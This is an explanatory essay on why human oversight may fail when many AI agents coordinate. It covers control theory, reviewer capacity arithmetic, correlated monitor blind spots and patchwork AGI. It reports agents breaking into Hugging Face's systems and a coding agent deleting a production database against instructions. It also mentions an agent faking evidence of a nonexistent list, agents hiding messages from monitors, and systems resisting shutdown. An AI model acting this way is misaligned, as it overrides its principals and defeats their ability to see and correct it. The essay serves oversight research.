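# Loss of control over distributed AI systems: why oversight may fail when many systems coordinate, and whether the point of failure can be known in advance

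## What does it mean to lose control of many AI systems at once?

In the AI safety literature, loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Most of that literature is about a single system, usually a very capable one. A narrower worry is that people might be able to control any one AI system they run and still lose control of many once the systems coordinate, meaning that they adjust their actions to one another, whether or not anyone told them to. Some who hold this view add that the loss would come at a threshold in the number of systems, their speed or their degree of connection, beyond which human oversight stops working. If that is right, it matters a great deal whether anyone can find the threshold before crossing it.

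The systems at issue are agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human involvement. Examples of these actions in The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* include accessing email, browsing the web and writing code. A distributed AI system is a collection of many agents whose joint behaviour matters, whoever owns them.

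Loss of control over AI systems was a mostly theoretical subject until July 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called it the first real-world case of loss of control. Whether they were right depends on what the phrase means, and people define it differently.

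### Control as a loop

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even people who discuss loss of control at length rarely say what control is. They define someone as being in control when they can set goals that are plausibly attainable and would not come about anyway, and then reliably achieve them. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, or a lottery, because players can win but not reliably. The "someone" may be a person, a company, a state, or a loose community such as the world's mathematicians.

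On this account, being in control requires four things, and a thermostat illustrates most of them. It has a goal, say 20°C, and a way to change that goal when circumstances change. It also has a working control loop, in which it senses the temperature, decides whether the room needs heat, intervenes by switching on the boiler, and senses again to check the result. For the deciding step, Chin and colleagues draw on a theorem from the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who argued in 1970 that a good regulator must have a model of whatever it regulates. A supervisor who sees everything a group of agents does, but doesn't know how the agents affect one another, may still choose the wrong intervention.

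The third condition is requisite variety, Ashby's term for having a wide enough range of responses to match the range of disturbances. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it. So does a powerful heater whose thermostat reads the temperature once a year, because variety includes timing. Chin and colleagues count only what a system will do in practice, not everything it can do, so a boiler capped at half power has half the variety. By the same reasoning, a company with an off switch that nobody dares to press lacks that response.

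The fourth condition applies to any system whose parts have their own goals. Those goals must align sufficiently with each other and with the goal of the whole. For example, a delivery company sets routes and bonuses so that drivers pursuing their own goals deliver parcels on time, without head office steering the trucks.

A person overseeing one AI agent can often meet all four conditions without noticing. An engineer gives a coding agent a task, reads the changes it proposes, rejects the bad ones and closes the session if the agent strays from the task. If the same engineer has a thousand agents that read each other's work, each condition becomes a separate problem. Chin and colleagues identify one of the difficulties, which is that too many small disturbances can arrive at once. Their framework lists what to check, but it does not yet explain how many interacting agents behave, which they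 leave to further work.

They also stress that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. In July, for example, Hugging Face detected and contained the intruder on its own systems before it knew whose agents were involved. Hugging Face had recovered some control when the agents' owner had not yet noticed a problem.

Chin and colleagues' definition depends mostly on whether people can get what they want, and much less on whether they command the machines, so they conclude that AI loss of control has existed for a long time. Their examples include Air Canada's chatbot, which offered discounts against company policy. A term that covers both a mistaken discount and the end of humanity is no help in deciding when to worry. For most questions about agents, it is more useful to define control over an AI system as the ability to set its goals, see what it does, and correct or stop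 it in time. Oversight is the seeing and correcting part, whether people do it themselves or through tools they direct. The broader definition is still needed for cases in which every machine obeys but people can no longer steer what happens.

### What counts as losing it

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defined loss of control strictly, as one or more general-purpose systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Chin and colleagues list the 2026 edition among the works that still define the problem as AI operating outside human control.

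The 2025 edition also distinguished active from passive loss of control. In the active form, AI systems work against the people overseeing them, for instance by concealing what they do or resisting shutdown. In the passive form, people hand important decisions to systems that are too fast, opaque or complicated for meaningful oversight, or they stop checking.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the panel's first brief on 21 September. The panel defines loss of control as the point when people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". The loss does not have to be permanent, so one that lasts a weekend can qualify. In the same announcement, Bengio gave three conditions that together could cause such a loss: the system's goal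 is misaligned, it is capable enough to act on that goal, and its surroundings leave it free to do so.

In the brief's sense, a misaligned system consistently pursues a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions. A system that makes ordinary errors improves as it becomes more competent, but the panel warns, in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, that greater competence can make a misaligned system's behaviour worse. Bengio's conditions describe the active form of loss of control well but fit the passive form badly, because a firm can lose control of a set of agents that have no misaligned goal.

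The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control in nearly the same words as the UN panel, as humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down "a model". That wording arguably covers a thousand copies of one model, but it does not cover a market of agents built on a dozen models, which is not obviously "an autonomous AI system" either. Of the three definitions, only the *International AI Safety Report*'s plainly covers a group, because it includes the words "one or more".

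Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the definitions, found no consensus, and sorted scenarios instead. They went through 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a price on. The price stands in for severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and for persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They ended up with three degrees:

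- Deviation is limited harm that people can contain easily. In one of their examples a coding agent wiped a production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses, which is a US government figure from 2011, adjusted for inflation, for a cyberattack on data serious enough to count as a national-level event.
- Bounded loss of control is severe, and difficult and perhaps very expensive to contain, but people do contain it. In a scenario they take from Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and recovery drags on because the system resists removal. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
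- Strict loss of control is total and permanent. The remaining four scenarios all end in human extinction. As an illustration of a catastrophe on this scale, Stix and colleagues mention a nuclear winter followed by a long collapse of farming.

They do not regard deviation as loss of control at all, though they allow that some deviations may be early warnings of it.

The scheme is helpful, but it has a weakness that matters for groups of agents. Stix and colleagues could not price persistence separately, so they used the same dollar estimate on both axes of the chart. They judge the two quantities close enough for these 12 scenarios, which may be true, but in general agents can be hard to stop without causing expensive damage. The scheme would class a population of agents that nobody could remove as a deviation if it did little damage for the time being, even though the inability to stop it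 would make it much more serious.

The July incident seems to meet the UN panel's definition of loss of control, since for some days OpenAI could not constrain agents whose activity it had not detected. But the panel's page on the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, presents the incident only as a warning of one possible route to such a loss. Under the *International AI Safety Report*'s 2025 wording, it was not a loss of control, because OpenAI could regain control and did. On Apollo's scale it was a deviation, unless its costs exceeded $1.4 billion; Booth describes the immediate consequences as limited. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, counts it among "significant loss of control events", Hindustan Times reports. These people mostly agree on what happened but disagree about how bad and how lasting a failure must be to count as a loss of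 control.

Others object to the term "loss of control". In a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that talk of "rogue" AI and "loss of human control" mistakes a faulty reward function for autonomy. Khlaaf says the system was doing the task it had directions and access to do. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) accuse the UN panel of presenting a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery.

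These are good objections to an account of blame, and they affect the choice of remedy, since liability law may do more than further alignment research. They are weaker objections to the concept of loss of control, which describes a state that can have ordinary causes. A company that cannot see what its agents are doing lacks control over them, whether the agents are scheming or merely pursuing a badly designed score. The critics are right to object to the word "loss", though, because a company cannot lose an ability it never built.

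### Who holds the off switch

"Many AI systems" can describe at least three quite different arrangements, and for questions of control the main difference is who could stop them.

A developer can run one model thousands of times in parallel, with each copy on its own task. The copies come from the same training, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all, and their mistakes will not average out the way independent mistakes might. Stopping them is simple in principle, because one organisation usually runs the servers and can halt every copy if it knows something is wrong and no copy is running elsewhere. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can download and run it, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

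In an orchestrated team, a lead agent divides a job among other agents, which may be built on models from several suppliers. The firm that runs the team can halt the lead agent or withdraw the team's permissions, and each supplier can cut off access to its own model. Spreading the power to stop the team across several parties is a safeguard, but a weaker one when they need to agree on using it. Stopping the lead agent also does not guarantee that the others stop cleanly, because one may be halfway through a payment or a change to a database.

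In open populations, agents with many owners meet in a market or on a network, as shopping agents or the trading agents of rival banks might. No one gave them a common task, and no one can stop them all. Under draft guidance that the Reserve Bank of India published in June 2026, regulated firms would have to keep the ability to override, suspend or deactivate their models, with a kill switch if necessary, Hindustan Times reports. A bank with such a switch can stop its own agents but not another bank's, even if its own were reacting to them. An exchange can suspend trading and a regulator can issue orders, but these measures reach only part of the population and also affect owners whose agents did nothing wrong.

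AI systems that start out working separately can begin to coordinate. OpenAI's test agents began as copies working on separate tasks and, according to The Indian Express, ended up dividing labour among themselves. Nobody had appointed a lead agent that could be switched off.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

The UN panel's definition of loss of control describes a state and includes no quantity that anyone could monitor as it approached a limit. Hindustan Times mistakenly calls the definition "a practical threshold". This mistake is common and worth avoiding, because people use "threshold" for three things that behave differently.

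A control threshold is the value of some quantity beyond which oversight stops being effective. The quantity might be the number of agents, their speed, the strength of their interaction or the cost of shutting them down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's reviewers can read 500 agent logs a day. They can read everything if the agents produce 400 logs a day, but only one in ten if they produce 5,000. The threshold depends on the reviewers as much as on the agents, and it rises if the firm hires more reviewers or builds better tools. It need not be sharp, since at 501 logs the reviewers miss only one. If the firm cuts back to 400 logs a day, its reviewers can catch up.

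A group of AI systems reaches a tipping point when a small change causes a large shift in the group's behaviour that undoing the change does not reverse. For example, trading agents might copy one another a little more after each software update until they all settle on the same bad practice. Rolling back the last update might not end the practice, because every agent now observes all the others following it. Reviewers could have read every log and still had no control over the outcome.

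A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which a policy or law requires extra safeguards. People set this level and can change it. The obligations begin when agents reach it, though they may behave exactly as they did the day before.

The three thresholds need not be crossed in any particular order. A company could stay below every threshold in its own policy while its reviewers fall too far behind to catch up. A population of agents could also reach a tipping point while oversight was working well, and people would be able to watch it happen. Evidence for one kind of threshold is therefore weak evidence for another. Unread logs, for example, are not enough to show that an irreversible collapse will follow.

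### The argument in premises

The general argument has parts that different people defend for different reasons. Set out separately, they are:

1. Limited oversight. People and their tools can see and correct only so much, and the number and speed of agents can outgrow that capacity.
2. Joint capability. A group of agents can do things that none of its members can do alone, so tests of single agents understate what the group can do.
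3. Collective behaviour. Agents that each behave acceptably can, by interacting, settle into a harmful pattern that outlasts its cause. This is one kind of emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of a group that nobody can read off from tests of its members one at a time.
4. Unsanctioned coordination. Agents sometimes coordinate without permission, and sometimes against the safeguards around them.
5. Failed containment. Agents can spread or copy themselves faster than people can find and remove them.
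6. Dependence. People can come to rely on agents so heavily that stopping them costs more than anyone is willing to pay, even if no agent resists.
7. Abruptness. At least one of these changes happens sharply, at a particular value of some quantity, and not by degrees.
8. Foreknowledge. Someone could measure that quantity and estimate the critical value before reaching it.

Any one of four premises may be enough for people to lose sight or command of a group of AI systems: limited oversight, joint capability, collective behaviour or unsanctioned coordination. For the loss to last, either containment must also fail or people must have come to depend on the agents too much to switch them off.

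None of that requires a threshold. Control could be lost gradually as more logs go unread, and Stix and colleagues allow for this when they call loss of control a "creeping problem" whose moment may be difficult to pinpoint. The claim that the loss would be abrupt needs separate evidence, because a sceptic can accept all of premises 1 to 6 and still think the decline would be gradual enough for people to notice and respond.

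Even if control is lost abruptly at a real threshold, people may not be able to predict it, because it may come without usable warning. Russell raised an easier version of this problem at the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit, when he asked at what point someone should have known that OpenAI's agents had got out. His question is easier because the threshold had already been crossed, in a company's own computers, and investigators could study the records afterwards. The newspaper's reporter concluded that no one seems to have an answer.

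## Why might oversight that works for one system fail for many?

The premise of limited oversight could hold even for agents that never resist correction, provided they do more than people can check. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the speed and volume of agents' actions already cause trouble when one person is responsible for one agent, and that the trouble becomes acute when a few people are responsible for many. The usual support for this is a law from cybernetics and some arithmetic, and the arithmetic is the stronger support.

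### Ashby's law and its limit

If every disturbance needs its own response, a regulator with fewer responses than disturbances will sometimes give two disturbances the same response, which will be wrong for at least one of them. Ashby's law of requisite variety rests on this point.

The law also has a form in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A choice between two equally likely options is 1 bit, and a choice among eight is 3 bits. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* gives this version:

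H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K

H(E) is the variety left in the outcome, H(D) is the variety of the disturbances, and H(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses. H(R|D) is the regulator's ignorance, or how unpredictable its response remains to someone who knows the disturbance. K is buffering, the variety that something absorbs without any decision, as thick walls do for a heated room.

Suppose an agent that handles refunds can fail in eight equally common ways, each needing a different correction. That is 3 bits of disturbance, but a reviewer who can only approve or block has at most 1 bit of response. If nothing buffers the faults, at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits remain in the outcome, even when the reviewer always recognises the fault. All 3 bits remain if the reviewer approves or blocks at random, because H(R|D) then equals H(R), or if the reviewer approves everything, because H(R) is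 then zero.

But the owner of the refund agent may care only that no wrong refund goes out. Blocking achieves that for all eight faults, so two responses are enough. A controller needs to match only the variety that affects the outcome being controlled. A popular version of the law says the controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* warns that this does not hold in general because it leaves out K. Its counterexample is a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons with only two actions, moving more randomly or less randomly. A $50 cap on refunds similarly limits the damage from any one mistake without anyone having to read anything.

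The law also doesn't imply that control collapses at any particular number of agents. If 1,000 identical agents err independently, the entropy of their combined disturbances is 1,000 times that of one agent, and if they tend to err together, it is lower. So the variety that oversight must match grows no faster than the number of agents, unless their interactions create disturbances that no single agent would cause. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses the law to argue that a one-time audit is inadequate as the only check on a fleet of agents that keep choosing new paths. It describes this as a qualitative application of the law and not a proof, which seems right.

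### How much can people check?

If a firm runs 1,000 agents that each perform 20 consequential actions an hour, such as sending a payment or changing a live database, together they perform 20,000 an hour. Ten reviewers who each check 60 actions an hour would check 600, or 3%. The firm would need 334 reviewers to check them all.

With the same invented rates and the same ten reviewers, the figures for other numbers of agents are:

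| Agents | Actions an hour | Share the reviewers can check | Possible pairs of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 100% | 45 |
| 30 | 600 | 100% | 435 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 30% | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 3% | 499,500 |
| 30,000 | 600,000 | 0.1% | 449,985,000 |

The number of agents in the last row is plausible. In September 2026, Anthropic put the number running at once on one of its internal platforms at about 30,000. That is a count of agents, not consequential actions, and many of the agents may have been writing code that an automatic test could check.

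The claim that oversight gets disproportionately harder as agents are added rests on the number of possible pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n agents. Going from 10 agents to 1,000 multiplies the number of agents by 100 and the number of pairs by 11,100. But a lead agent with 999 workers that report only to it has 999 links, far fewer than the 499,500 possible pairs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's AI Safety Institute, found that few of the firms it consulted in several industries deliberately connect their agents to one another. The main exception was coding tools in which a lead agent starts workers for parts of a task. The number of possible pairs is therefore an upper limit on two-way interactions and a poor guide to how many occur. Agents that do communicate can still produce a large volume of material. METR,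 an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 70,000 messages and files in the Hugging Face incident, which would take one reviewer almost 1,170 hours at 60 an hour.

In the example, ten reviewers can keep up with 30 agents. If they check a sample of actions afterwards, the share they check falls gradually as more agents are added. But if every action has to wait for approval, adding more agents makes the queue grow without limit. With 1,000 agents it grows by 19,400 actions an hour, so an action that joins at the end of the first hour waits more than 32 hours.

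Waits also grow before reviewers reach their limit. In the standard queueing model of one reviewer, where requests arrive at random and take a minute on average to review, the average wait is 1 minute when the reviewer is busy half the time, 9 minutes at 90% and 99 minutes at 99%. With the same staff and agents, oversight can therefore decline gradually or abruptly, depending on how the firm organises approval.

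These calculations overestimate the reviewers because they assume that people check the six-hundredth action as carefully as the first. Reid and colleagues describe how people overseeing rapid, high-volume processes come to trust the machine too much, approve requests by reflex and eventually lose the skills needed to spot mistakes. A reviewer in that state can still record 60 approvals an hour. Commercial incentives do not help much, since developers largely judge agents by speed, accuracy and throughput and treat oversight as a separate matter, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

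Oversight also depends on what the reviewer sees. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one step. It recommends that evaluations of oversight measure detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental workload and recovery. It reports no established threshold for operators who supervise many agents at once, so nobody can yet replace the 30 in the example with a measured number. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports from work by Zhu and colleagues that the problem is worst where tasks are easy to perform and hard to verify, so the number would also differ from task to task.

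### When the right response comes too late

Oversight also fails when detection and response together take longer than the harm takes to happen. Chin and colleagues give the example of a security guard who passes one entrance every three minutes. An intruder has two and a half minutes to force it unseen, so even a guard able to stop an intruder may never encounter one.

All of this can happen with one agent. The number of agents matters because the same engineers respond to all of them. If each agent needs an hour of attention once every 1,000 hours, ten agents cause an incident about every 100 hours, and a single engineer is nearly always free. A thousand agents cause one every hour on average, so the engineer is always busy and incidents begin to queue like the approvals above. Engineers also have less time to respond when agents pass work to one another, because a fault can spread before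 anyone reaches the agent where it began.

A firm can avoid the race by holding actions until someone approves them, but then those actions queue for approval. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests a compromise in which software works out which planned actions depend on the one awaiting approval and lets the others go ahead. This should work well for agents on separate tasks, but it will help less when agents build on each other's results, because more of their work depends on the action on hold.

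The alternative is to let agents act and undo their mistakes. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) suggests that emergency kill switches and rollbacks may not always work, partly because some actions are irreversible. It adds that effective oversight may restrict agents' autonomy so much that they are no longer worth deploying. Mistakes are even harder to undo when they involve more than one organisation. A firm can restore its own database from a backup, but Reid and colleagues note that it cannot alone reverse a binding commitment its agent has made to another firm, and that resolving contract disputes through lawyers is slow.

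### Why reading every action may not be enough

Even if the firm hires 334 reviewers and they work fast enough, they could still miss harm that results from a series of harmless steps. Suppose one agent exports patients' postcodes, another their dates of birth and another their diagnoses, all without names but with the same record numbers. Each export looks acceptable, but anyone who joins the files may be able to identify the patients. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, none of which is decisive.

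Reviewers who sample single actions will almost never see all three exports. If they check a random 3% of actions, the chance is 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03, or 27 in a million. If they sample 3% of whole jobs instead, the chance rises to 3%, provided the records connect the exports to one job. This kind of harm does not require the group to have any new ability, so it is separate from patchwork AGI, the idea that general capability could belong to a network of narrower agents.

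A real but mild case occurred in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. Reid and colleagues report that in 2025 an agent running OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. A Claude agent asked to look it up created an empty file with a suitable name, which the other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list. Few reviewers would have objected to an empty file. But people did notice the mistake and repeatedly told the agents that there was no list, so the failure was more in correcting the mistake than in detecting it.

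Reviewers may also be unable to read what agents write to each other. Most agents now reason and communicate in ordinary language because they were trained on human text. Reid and colleagues call this "somewhat fortuitous" and warn that further training for performance could favour forms of communication that are efficient but unreadable. Monitoring could make matters worse if it pressured agents to hide messages inside innocent-looking text. Rephrasing messages between agents blocks many of these hidden signals, but not all. Reid and colleagues also recommend keeping monitors' scores out of the agents' training, so that training does not reward evasion.

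Unreadable communication between agents is predicted but not yet common in deployed systems. It is more plausible that reviewers will struggle even when the messages are readable. Two firms' agents can exchange a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" and attach different meanings to it. The reasoning behind a decision may also be scattered over several agents' records, so that no single log contains it. In both cases, reviewers have as many responses as before but know less about which one to use, which corresponds to a rise in H(R|D) in Ashby's law.

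When agents have several owners, it may be nobody's job to monitor the whole system. Chin and colleagues mention two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs reacted to each other until one book cost more than $23 million. Simple rules can cause this. If one program always charges 1% less than its rival and the rival always charges 25% more, each round multiplies the price by about 1.24, and a $50 book passes $23 million after 62 rounds. Either owner could test its own program, find that it followed its rule, and conclude that nothing was wrong.

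Responsibility can be just as fragmented inside one firm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what overseers need to act, including authority, skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation and coordination with the other overseers. A firm may have all of these without any one person having both the authority and the understanding. Appointing one person to answer for everything does not solve this. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites an analysis by Fink, who warns that the human overseer could become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for failures they could not realistically prevent.

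### Can machines do the watching?

Few people who build agents expect humans to review everything the agents do. *The CASE Framework* (2026) describes a redesign in which machines handle the range of situations that arise, while people set the boundaries and remain responsible for the consequences. The number of AI monitors can grow with the number of agents, so humans and monitors together could check more than the 3% of actions in the example.

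Adding monitors helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same action 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if 5% of harmful actions fall into a blind spot they share, and each still misses 10% overall, all three miss about 5%. That is about 500 of every 10,000 harmful actions, instead of 10. Even a hundred monitors with the same blind spot would miss about 500.

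Monitors may share blind spots. Kim and colleagues, whose results Reid and colleagues report, evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This shows that models' errors are related, but getting the 5% in the example would require measuring how often one monitor misses the harmful actions that another misses. Barrak, whose work Reid and colleagues also report, studied something closer to oversight, a chain of agents that plan, execute and criticise. A bad plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

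Monitors built on different models should share fewer blind spots, so diversity is worth having. It is no guarantee, though, since the AI Village's agents came from several companies and an imaginary list still spread among them. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that AI monitors face the same risks as the agents they watch, and that finding a problem does not prevent it.

False alarms are a less obvious difficulty. Suppose each of the three monitors wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, independently of the others, and people check whatever any monitor flags. With 20,000 actions an hour, nearly all of them harmless, that produces about 594 false alarms an hour, almost as many as ten reviewers can handle. If people check only what all three monitors flag, the false alarms nearly disappear, but 27% of harmful actions get through, even if the monitors' errors are independent. Better monitors would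 improve both figures. But as long as people make the final decision on alarms, their capacity will still limit how many agents can be overseen, though that limit will be higher.

Random sampling works fairly well for flaws that recur. If a flaw makes 1% of the 20,000 actions harmful, a random sample of 600 contains six harmful actions on average and has only about a 0.2% chance of containing none. Having many identical agents helps, because a flaw in their shared model will turn up in many of their logs. But a 3% sample misses a single harmful action 97% of the time. If the agents take one such action an hour, reviewers need about a day to have an even chance of seeing any.

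So a sensible firm would review riskier actions more closely. Reid and colleagues recommend sorting actions by risk, with automatic rules for small, reversible ones and human review for irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact ones. If 2% of the 20,000 actions are high-risk, ten reviewers can check all 400 and still have time for a random sample of 200 others. This is probably the best practical reply to the capacity argument, but it depends on recognising dangerous actions in advance, and all three hospital exports would have gone into the low-risk group.

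A firm can also make its agents communicate through one shared service, where it can record, limit or pause messages instead of watching up to 499,500 pairs of agents. Amazon's marketplace was such a place for the two booksellers. A price ceiling there would have stopped the spiral without anyone understanding either program, which is buffering in Ashby's sense. The approach is weaker if agents can open new channels while they run, and a message service does not cover everything that agents share. In the AI Village, the false belief passed from one agent to another through a shared file system, without any message. In a market with many owners, there may be no single service to watch.

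Together, the replies considerably weaken the simplest version of the argument, in which people fall behind because they cannot read everything. They are less effective against the version in which the harm is of a kind that nobody wrote a rule for, or comes from a combination of actions that nobody thought to examine together.

### What the argument predicts

Firms could test the capacity argument with records they already keep or could easily start keeping. Reid and colleagues suggest tracking the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, the time reviewers spend on each request, how often they overrule an agent, and how many planted errors they catch. If a firm adds agents but keeps the same reviewers, approvals per hour should rise, time per request should fall, and reviewers should catch a smaller share of planted errors that are no harder to spot than before. A manager who looked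 only at the number of approvals would think oversight was improving.

As a firm adds monitors built on the same model, the share of harm they all miss is likely to fall quickly and then stop falling. Using monitors built on different models is likely to bring that share lower. Reviewers are also likely to miss a planted fault more often when testers split it into harmless-looking steps across several agents than when one agent performs all the steps. This gap is likely to widen as the number of agents grows, unless the firm's records link the steps.

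The argument could also be wrong. If a firm went from 100 agents to 10,000 with the same ten reviewers, and the reviewers and their tools still caught the same share of planted errors and stopped them as quickly, that would be strong evidence against a capacity limit in that range. This evidence would cover only the kinds of error someone had thought to plant.

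## Can a group of AI systems do what none of its members can?

The three hospital agents in the earlier example caused harm together without doing anything difficult. The premise of joint capability is stronger, because it concerns tasks that every member would fail at alone.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) apply this premise to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to perform any task that people routinely perform. Most safety research assumes that AGI would arrive as one very capable system. Tomašev and colleagues argue that it might first arrive as a network of narrower agents, which they call a patchwork AGI.

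### How a patchwork would work

In one example, a group of AI agents produces a financial analysis. A lead agent, or orchestrator, splits the job into parts and assigns them to the others. A second agent uses a search tool to find market news and company filings. A third, specialised in reading documents, extracts revenue and net income from the filings, and a fourth runs code to analyse the trends. The lead agent then combines the results into a report that no agent in the group could have produced alone.

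Agents that run on the same model can have different skills, because developers give each agent tools and instructions that suit one field and may make it worse at others. The network doesn't need a lead agent, since agents could find each other in a directory or buy each other's services in a market. Some of the workers could be people. Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if people did only narrow tasks and the agents set the objectives.

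Splitting up work among agents is worthwhile only if connecting them takes little work. Suppose 20 agents each need to use 50 tools. If every combination needs its own connector, developers have to write 1,000 of them. With a shared standard, each agent and each tool has to support it only once, which makes 70 implementations. Two such standards are Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to data sources, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which connects agents to each other. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents. The network stays sparse while connections are hard to build, but if they become almost effortless, it could grow faster than anyone builds safeguards for it.

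A network can be more general than any of its members even if some member could do each of its jobs alone. For example, a network that sends each job to the right member among a translator, a programmer and a tax specialist can do more kinds of work than any one of them. The financial report requires more, because the agents have to work together on one job. Much of the disagreement about patchwork AGI is about how often that kind of joint work succeeds.

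### Services and group agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a well-known early version of this idea, in which AI reaches very high levels of ability through Comprehensive AI Services, a growing collection of systems that each perform bounded tasks. The collection becomes general because one of the services develops new ones. If no system can yet translate some rare language, for example, the development service builds one that can. Drexler put this as "Automated service development is general intelligence" in a talk the same month, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019).

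Drexler thought this arrangement could be safer than a single general agent, since people would choose the goals and services could check each other. But he also listed the conditions for avoiding "emergent agent-like behaviors" as a subject for further study. Tomašev and colleagues worry mainly about a network that becomes general without anyone designing it to, in which case nobody would have built in those checks.

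They also draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that a group such as a company can be an agent with beliefs and goals that differ from those of its members. Voting shows how this can happen. Suppose three AI agents decide whether to pay an invoice, and the rule is to pay if the goods arrived and the price is correct. The first agent believes both. The second believes that the goods arrived but the price is wrong, and the third believes that the price is correct but the goods didn't arrive. Two of the three would refuse to pay. But if the agents vote on each condition separately, each passes by two votes to one, so the group pays.

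No agent in this example malfunctions, yet someone who knew each agent's verdict on the invoice would predict the group's decision wrongly. But the example concerns the group's judgement, and a group can have its own judgements without being more capable than its members.

### What tests of single agents could miss

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous task has three stages, and each of three agents succeeds at its own stage 90% of the time and almost never at the other two. Tested alone on the whole task, each agent would score close to zero, but together they would succeed 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If someone then improved the software coordinating them so that it caught and repaired half of the failed stages, each stage would succeed 95% of the time and the group would succeed 86% of the time, even though the models hadn't changed.

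This matters for control because safety tests often take place when a developer releases a new model, and an improvement in coordination might not trigger one. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network could suddenly become a patchwork AGI when someone introduces a better orchestrator. The same arithmetic also limits what groups can do. If the task had 30 stages instead of three, even the improved group would succeed only 21% of the time.

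The obvious remedy is to test groups directly. A firm that sells a ready-made team of agents can do this, but it is much harder when the agents come from many firms. There are almost four million ways to choose four agents from 100, though most of those groups would never form. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes in an essay on interacting agents that most safety evaluations happen inside individual laboratories and no framework requires or enables laboratories to test their agents together.

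Tomašev and colleagues propose several signs that a patchwork AGI has arrived. The main one is that groups routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. Observers could also track the hardest tasks the best groups complete, and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. Another sign would be stable, closely connected clusters forming in the network, which they call "intelligence cores". They admit that a patchwork AGI "may lack a clear moment of arrival" and that its emergence could be continuous, in which case observers would need to follow trends as well as thresholds.

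They don't think a patchwork would necessarily be harder to control than a single AGI. Messages and payments between agents are easier to inspect than the internal workings of a model, at least in a market that someone runs.

### Do teams outperform single agents?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with single agents in 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark. (They are not the Kim and colleagues who measured the errors that models share.) They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave teams and single agents the same tools and the same total computing budget. The percentage of tasks completed on five of the six benchmarks, averaged over the models, was:

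| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Lead agent with workers | Debating peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

The "separate agents" worked alone, and a program joined their answers without comparing them. On the sixth benchmark, which involved command-line work, one agent completed 34% of the tasks, separate agents 35% and a lead agent with workers 28%. Across all the benchmarks and structures, using a team lowered performance by 0.3% on average, but the effect varied enormously.

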